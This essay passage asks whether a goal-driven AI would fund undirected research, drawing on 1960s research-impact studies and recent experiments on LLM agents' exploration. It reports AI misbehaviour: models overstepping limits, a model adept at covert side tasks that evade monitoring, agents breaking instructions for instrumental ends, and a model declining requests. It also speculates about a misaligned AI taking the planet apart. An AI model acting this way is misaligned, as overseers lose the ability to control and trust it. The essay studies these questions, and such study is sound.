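In the 1960s, two American government bodies tried to find out how much useful technology comes from undirected research, and they got nearly opposite answers. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report of a study by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 20 weapons systems and other military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with its predecessor, picked out the new technology and traced it back to the ideas behind it. They identified 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it.

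Of these events, 61% were aimed at the requirements of a specific system. More than 85% of the technological events happened after a group working on applications had defined the problem. The report takes this as evidence that a specific goal speeds up the use of scientific knowledge, which would favor an AI that studies only what it needs.

Early results from the project caused a controversy in 1966, and the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a study in response. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) follows five civilian innovations back to their origins: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation, a chemical technique. The researchers found that all five originated in "nonmission research", meaning research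 done to understand something rather than to apply it. About 70% of the events they traced were nonmission research.

The Hindsight teams counted only work done after the Second World War, which limited them to about 20 years. The TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. Their history of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with the first commercial use in the early 1950s.

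A short window leaves out more undirected research than directed research, because undirected research usually takes longer to find a use. The Hindsight teams found that basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to appear in a system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. In the TRACES histories, 70% of the nonmission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones.

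These percentages let us estimate what TRACES would have found with a shorter window. The table starts with 100 events, 70 of them nonmission, and for simplicity treats the other 30 as mission-oriented.

| How far back the study looks | Nonmission events found | Other events found | Nonmission share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 30 years | 49 | 23 | 68% |
| 20 years | 21 | 19 | 53% |
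| 10 years | 11 | 11 | 48% |

With a 20-year window, the study would have missed 49 of the 70 nonmission events, and the nonmission share would have fallen to about half. That is still far more than the handful of events that the Hindsight teams attributed to basic science, so the window explains only part of the disagreement.

Some of the remaining difference between the two studies probably comes from what each one looked at. A new missile mostly improves on an old one, whereas the first video recorder had no real predecessor and was closer to the science behind it. They also classified research differently, so measuring a material's properties might count as technology in one study and as nonmission research in the other. Both sponsors also had an interest in the answer, since the Defense Department wanted efficient weapons research and the Foundation's budget depended on the value of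 basic science.

Counting events also treats them all as equally important. The transistor was one of the few basic-science events in Hindsight, and it changed nearly every later weapon. The Hindsight report warns against concluding that fundamental research has little value. It says that people who wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier could hardly have invented the transistor without any knowledge of wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids. It also points out that engineers learn Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations as undergraduates, so every system in the study relied on old undirected research that the count left out.

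### What an AI could learn from the two studies

The Hindsight report found that four groups of scientific events mattered to an especially large number of systems: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems engineers faced. This finding is a better clue to how an AI might choose its research than either of the report's headline results. A paperclip maximizer might favour the same kind of research, studying the general behaviour of metals with its factories in mind, without needing to know which machine would benefit.

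The planners in the study were often wrong about what they needed to know. Development of the Lance missile, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 transport aircraft began only after someone gave an assurance that the necessary science and technology already existed, but some of it did not. About 41% of the events for Lance came after development had started, as did about 60% of those for the Minuteman II missile. An AI might plan better, but if it studied only what it expected to need, it should still expect gaps in its knowledge.

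A fast AI could fill many gaps in its knowledge when it came to them. Flexner gives the example of Albert Einstein's work on an ideal gas in 1924 and 1925, which seemed to have no practical importance until physicists used it about 15 years later to explain the strange behaviour of liquid helium. Because the theory already existed, they didn't have to develop it. If an AI could develop such a theory in an afternoon, it would have much less reason to develop it 15 years early.

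Looking only for what is useful fails unless the AI knows that something is missing. In 1860, an engineer who wanted a better telegraph could have looked for thicker cables or stronger batteries, but would not have known to look for radio waves. Deutsch's argument about creativity implies that nobody can list an idea as a requirement before having it. An AI that did research only when its factories had a problem might never learn of a completely different way to make things.

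The Hindsight teams also found that a significant number of important scientific contributions came from people who were not recognised experts. In the cases they examined, a researcher's peers knew about the work but disagreed about its merit, and the researcher broke with them and found funding elsewhere. The report concludes that every field needs more than one source of funds. A singleton would be the only source, so one mistaken estimate could end a whole line of research. It could protect itself by setting up several independent evaluators, each able to fund projects the others rejected.

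### Patents and papers

Modern databases let researchers trace far more inventions than teams could in the 1960s. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used citations to link 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles. Of the articles cited at least once, 80% connected forward to a later patent, and 61% of patents connected back to an article. The typical distance was two to four steps, where an article cited by a patent is one step away and an article cited by that article is two.

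The 80% figure fits Flexner's view because it suggests that very little science stays cut off from technology, but it may overstate how much of that science inventors needed. Citation chains spread quickly. If every article cites 20 others, a patent that cites one article could reach 20 articles at two steps, 400 at three and 8,000 at four, and the inventor may have needed very few of them. The figure also leaves out articles that nobody ever cited.

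The links don't show why anyone did the research, either. A chemist trying to make a stronger glue and a chemist curious about large molecules could publish the same article. So the study gives an AI good reason to expect practical benefits from a wide range of subjects, but it can't show that the AI would have to value those subjects for themselves.

### Exploring widely as a policy

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* gives the example of treasure buried under an odd patch of dirt. As with Maxwell's equations, nobody could have said in advance what the benefit of investigating would be. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI could learn from past cases which kinds of investigation tend to be useful. This answer applies to whole fields of science as well as to small investigations like digging up the dirt.

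The usual formula for the value of information seems to give an unpromising project a value of zero, because the AI can't name any result that would change its plans. The AI can avoid this by estimating the value of a whole class of projects. Suppose it looks back at 10,000 projects that had no foreseeable use and finds that three of them turned out to be useful, each raising its output by one part in a million. The average gain per project was then

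3/10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

so another project of the same kind is worth doing if it uses less than that share of the AI's resources. For an AI with the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable, that would be up to six galaxies.

As the AI learned more, it could divide the class into smaller ones. It might find that all three successes came from 2,000 projects in physics, and none from 8,000 in natural history. If it began by treating every success rate as equally likely, it would still give the next project in natural history about a one-in-8,000 chance, so it shouldn't assume that the field is useless. At those odds, a similar gain would justify using up to two and a half galaxies. After eight million failures, the limit would be about a four-hundredth of a galaxy, which is still hundreds of millions of stars.

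So an AI with this many resources would narrow its research only slowly if open-ended work yielded few useful discoveries. It would be more likely to stop open-ended work because it was approaching technological maturity, when even a complete surprise could add very little to its capabilities.

The estimate also assumes that future surprises will resemble past ones. A record compiled in 1850 would have contained nothing like nuclear energy. The AI could allow for this by looking at how often completely new kinds of discovery had appeared and setting aside some resources for subjects with no record. Its guess at how much to set aside could be wrong by a large factor, but research on beetles and fossils would use so few resources that the AI might do well to guess high.

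Yudkowsky and Soares think that something unlike either human curiosity or pure calculation will probably drive an AI to investigate. If a superintelligence does rely on pure calculation, Flexner's examples give it a reason to explore, but not to enjoy exploring.

A paperclip maximizer that doubted its own estimates might even create AIs that loved discovery, give them laboratories and leave them alone, much as Flexner wanted universities to do with scholars. But these AIs would have goals of their own and might resist when the paperclip maximizer wanted to use their laboratories as raw material. It would probably prefer to get the same variety from programs it could control, such as a form of novelty search.

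### What the policy would leave out

For a long time, the research of such an AI could look much like that of a civilisation that valued knowledge for its own sake. It might have departments of entomology and number theory, and let them follow odd results wherever they led. It would differ in which questions it left unfinished. If it studied how a beetle finds its way, it might stop once it had a navigation method that worked, without asking how the beetle's ability evolved.

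A misaligned AI might also collect a great deal of information that it never tried to understand. If it scanned the Earth's insects, fossils and manuscripts before taking the planet apart, it might only need to store the scans so that it could study them later. They could remain unread for millions of years unless a problem in a factory made one of them relevant.

The policy would also exclude questions whose answers could never affect production, such as what a dead language sounded like or which of two equivalent theories gives the better explanation. The AI would investigate such questions only while the chance of useful side effects seemed to justify the effort, and it wouldn't mind if the original question had no answer.

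Flexner hoped the Institute for Advanced Study would produce useful results, but he refused to defend it on that ground because he thought a poem or a mathematical truth needed no further justification. A paperclip maximizer might fund an institute just like his, with no duties or deadlines, and close it once it was too unlikely to produce another useful theorem.

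## What current AI systems do when they explore

Researchers can test existing AIs to see what present training methods produce, which thought experiments about paperclip maximizers can't show. Most recent tests use large language models, often running as agents, which means that a program gives the model tools and keeps prompting it to take another step. An AI that took control of the future might have been trained very differently.

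### Agents with nothing to do

One way to look for curiosity is to give an agent no task. Szeider (2025) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. He ran each model three times, for ten cycles each time. The agent ended each cycle by writing itself a note, which it used to begin the next. It could also store memories and message a human operator, who answered but otherwise left it alone. Szeider found three patterns in the 18 runs.

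| What the agent did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gave itself a project and worked through it | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Ran experiments on its own thinking | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophised about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

One of the o3 agents chose to study ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with a chemical, and programmers have copied this method to find short paths through networks. The agent proposed adding a repellent for bad routes, worked out the mathematics for a simple two-route case, and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, so it imagined a run and found four bugs.

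Eleven of the 18 agents used their freedom mainly to think about themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by rereading its notes about itself instead, and described the failed prediction as an exciting discovery. An Opus agent covered the Ship of Theseus, Gödel's theorems, chaos theory and animal perception in ten cycles, but used all of them to think about itself.

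The instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so the runs can't show that it was curious or would have explored unasked. The agents also couldn't observe ants, or anything else outside the conversation, so their work was closer to writing about research than to doing it.

The differences between models are better evidence. GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 each kept to a single pattern across all three of their runs. If every run had fallen into one of the three patterns at random, the chance of three or more models doing this would have been only about 2%. But Szeider had set the models to vary their answers very little, which makes repetition less surprising, and he derived the patterns from the same runs he then sorted.

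None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep going after its session ended. An agent with a strong final goal would have had reason to do both, according to Bostrom's account of instrumental goals. These agents may have had no such goal, or ten cycles with a notepad may have given them too little opportunity to pursue one.

### Which tasks a model prefers

Making a model choose between tasks reveals a little more, because it has to give one up. Anthropic reported such a test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and behaviour. The company generated 3,600 tasks, most of them based on real requests, such as help with coding or writing. More unusual tasks included harmful requests and invitations to explore a topic of the model's own choosing. Anthropic repeatedly offered the model two tasks, asked it to complete the one it preferred,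 and ranked the tasks by how often the model chose them.

Mythos Preview preferred tasks that were helpful, harmless and difficult. Difficult tasks in this set also tended to be novel (correlation 0.76). Of the four Claude models compared, Mythos Preview had the strongest preference for difficulty and was the only one with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more freedom.

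Usefulness didn't explain all of this. When Anthropic changed the question to ask which task would be most helpful, the new ranking's correlation with the original was only 0.48, compared with 0.73 to 0.89 for other rewordings. In one case, the model chose to design an artwork about how a non-human animal senses the world instead of a cheap water filter, although it considered the filter more useful. An AI with such preferences might well study subjects that its goal doesn't require.

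Many of its favourite tasks involved invention rather than discovery, though. It liked constructing new languages as much as new kinds of music, mathematics or ecology, but it was much less keen when the language task was reduced to writing a simple vocabulary list. An AI could satisfy a taste for creating complicated new things without ever investigating the world.

Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed two intermediate versions of the same model, got a result that is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. The model's stated preferences favored creative and complex tasks, but when it had to pick, it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. Among harmless tasks in general, its stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between versions, and Anthropic has released newer models since. At the least, the Eleos result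 is a reason to give little weight to a model's stated interests.

### Whether the curiosity is imitation

Language models learn from human text, including a great deal written by people with free time and an interesting problem. A model that is told it is free to explore may simply continue the text as such a person would. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for what his agents did.

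Another possible source in Claude models is Claude's constitution, a document that describes the values and character Anthropic wants them to have and that it trains them to match. Mythos Preview's answers to Eleos described its identity as lying in values such as curiosity, honesty and care, and Eleos found that its behaviour and beliefs about itself closely matched the part of the constitution on Claude's nature. The commentary *Opus 4.7 Part 3: Model Welfare* concludes that a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, had learned to give approved answers about itself.

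Newer models raise the same doubt. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model often says it may describe its situation positively only because of its training. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports that Opus 5 often says it can't introspect reliably. Training may have produced these remarks too.

Another experiment by Szeider shows how much a model's account of itself can depend on the preceding text. He asked each model to rate its own conscious experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human), sometimes after swapping in a different model's conversation history. Grok 4 rated itself 1 on average with its own histories and 9.3 with Sonnet 4's. A model's claim to be fascinated by ants may therefore reflect the preceding ten pages more than any lasting interest.

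An AI that only imitates curiosity could still produce real science. But the origin of its curiosity matters for predicting what the AI would do once it was more powerful and could change itself. The argument that agents protect their final goals applies only to an AI that has such goals, and current models may not have stable ones.

Anthropic's observations of its models overstepping their limits fit this doubt. When the company monitored Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, it found such cases in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and the models seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal. However, monitoring can miss things. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

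### Whether training for reward narrows exploration

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which could strengthen or weaken any interest in new things that the models picked up from text. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using a game much like the row of levers described earlier. Three sizes of Google's Gemma2 model each had 50 presses to earn as much as possible from ten buttons with unpredictable payouts.

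Over 64 games, the smallest model tried an average of only four of the ten buttons per game, and the two larger models tried about 6.5. They mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses and kept pressing the best one they had found. Even in the simpler lever game, a player with 50 pulls should try nine levers.

Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to use a standard method that gives extra credit to buttons it has rarely tried. It identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, though, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of those it had already tried. This looks like a failure of skill more than a lack of interest, since exploring further would have earned it more.

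With reinforcement learning, the smallest model's coverage of the buttons fell at first but had risen by 12% after 30,000 training updates. Adding a bonus of one point for each untried button, a simple method related to novelty search, raised coverage from 50% to 70%. These models are small by current standards, and Schmied and colleagues say that research on the most advanced models is still needed.

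In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning often has the opposite effect. The usual method there is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Researchers test the result by giving a model k attempts at each problem. If it has a probability p of solving a problem on any one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

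1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table uses invented numbers to show how a model can get better at its first attempt while solving fewer problems overall.

| | Problems solved on one attempt | Problems solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, it has a 10% chance on every problem | 10% | 99.9% |
| After training, it always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest | 60% | 60% |

Real models show a milder form of this, which *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes to training for too long. First-attempt success on new problems mostly levels off after the first few passes through the training data, but further training keeps reducing the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

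Correct answers also become more alike. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 before and after a common form of this training, using three measures of variety on six sets of mathematics problems. All 18 scores fell. On one measure, the fall ranged from 8% on olympiad problems to 35% on school arithmetic. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares kinds of solution, ignoring differences in wording, and finds substantial losses of variety at three model sizes, in tasks from programming to planning.

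The likely reason is that the checker gives every correct solution the same reward. A model that has found one solution gets no extra reward for finding another, so chance events early in training can determine which one it uses. In the button game, by contrast, trying something new could raise the score. Both results fit the view that models explore about as much as training rewards them for exploring.

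Developers can therefore change the reward to encourage variety. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes several approaches, such as penalising a model for becoming too predictable, or rewarding it for solving a problem at least once in several attempts. In the study of solution kinds, a technique called mode replay increased both variety and performance. But results can depend on how variety is measured. Another method in the Qwen comparison raised one variety score on a set of competition problems from 0.58 to 1.00 and lowered a second from 0.57 to 0.25.

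A model that always solves an equation the same way may still be curious about other things. This narrowing would matter more if it affected which explanations an AI considered. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes models that never begin a certain kind of solution from models that begin it and then make mistakes. Only the models that never begin resemble the engineer of 1860 who wouldn't have thought of radio. Any narrowing hasn't stopped progress at the frontier so far, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at novel mathematical and scientific reasoning.

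### Inquiry in the service of a task

If intelligent agents tend to seek knowledge as a means to their goals, current models might already show signs of this when given a task. Most tests are for other instrumental goals, such as self-preservation. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether ten models would break instructions to do something more useful for a goal. It varied whether the agent was observed, how clear its instructions were, and whether it could succeed honestly, among other conditions.

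Such behaviour was rare across 1,680 trials, though most of the models showed it at least sometimes. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread, and three tasks accounted for 84.9%. Capable models therefore differed greatly in this tendency. The results also provide little evidence about science, because an agent that researched its task very thoroughly while following its instructions wouldn't count as a case.

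Another test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks based on the classic list of instrumental goals. Other AI models score each response from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counts as instrumental behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies the test to saved versions of the model OLMo-3 to look for changes during training. It also measures how often different judges agree, because a single changed verdict moves the overall rate by more than a percentage point.

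An agent that seeks knowledge as a means also has to judge when to stop, and current agents aren't always good at this. Anthropic describes a case in which Mythos Preview had to answer a simple question with a tool that returned nothing. It made 847 attempts, trying increasingly strange workarounds, before it apologised for failing. Tyler expected any capable agent to have a useful kind of boredom, but Mythos Preview evidently didn't have enough of it in this case. Yet some users reported that the same model gave up on tasks it called too difficult.

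### A test with useless information

None of these studies separates curiosity for its own sake from inquiry that serves a goal. Szeider's agents gave up nothing by exploring, and the Gemma2 models could earn points by doing so. A better test would require agents to give up some reward to get information that couldn't help them.

Suppose an agent has to pick the strongest of several alloys and is scored on its choice, minus whatever it spends on information. Before choosing, it can buy a laboratory result for one alloy, an explanation of how a certain beetle navigates, or a string of random digits. The beetle explanation can't affect the choice, so its value of information for this task is zero, and buying it at any price would lower the agent's score.

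| What is on offer | An agent that cares only about the score | An agent that also wants to find things out | An agent that buys whatever it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | Buys it if the expected gain exceeds the price | Buys it, perhaps at a slightly higher price | Buys it |
| Beetle explanation | Never buys it | Buys it if the price is low enough | Buys it |
| Random digits | Never buys them | Never buys them | Buys them |

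The most reward an agent would give up for the explanation would show how much it valued knowing about the beetle compared with doing well at the task. The test would look for a mild version of what *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls the "curse of curiosity", in which an agent gathers information indiscriminately and may spend its whole life on facts that don't matter.

It would be hard to guarantee that the information would be useless. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (2017) proposes that people are curious about whatever will most improve their ability to respond well in the future. An agent might buy the beetle explanation for the same reason. If it thought there was a one-in-50 chance that the explanation would later be worth 100 points, it would expect to gain by spending one point on it. To rule this out, the experimenter would need to erase the agent's memory after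 each trial, and the agent would have to believe in advance that this would happen.

Imitation is harder to rule out. The instructions shouldn't mention exploration, and the experimenter could vary the character they describe. If an agent bought beetle facts when the instructions called it a naturalist but not when they called it an accountant, it would probably be imitating the character. An agent that bought nothing might be obeying the instruction to score well, so some trials should let it spend spare points however it liked. Eleos did something similar when it told Mythos Preview that the user didn't mind whether certain tasks got done. The model then declined many requests for corporate cheerfulness that it would otherwise have carried out.

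The experimenter could also offer the agent a setting that would stop it from giving up points for useless facts in future trials. An agent that investigated only out of leftover habit should accept, because it would score higher without the habit. An agent that wanted knowledge about beetles for its own sake should decline and keep giving up points to get it.
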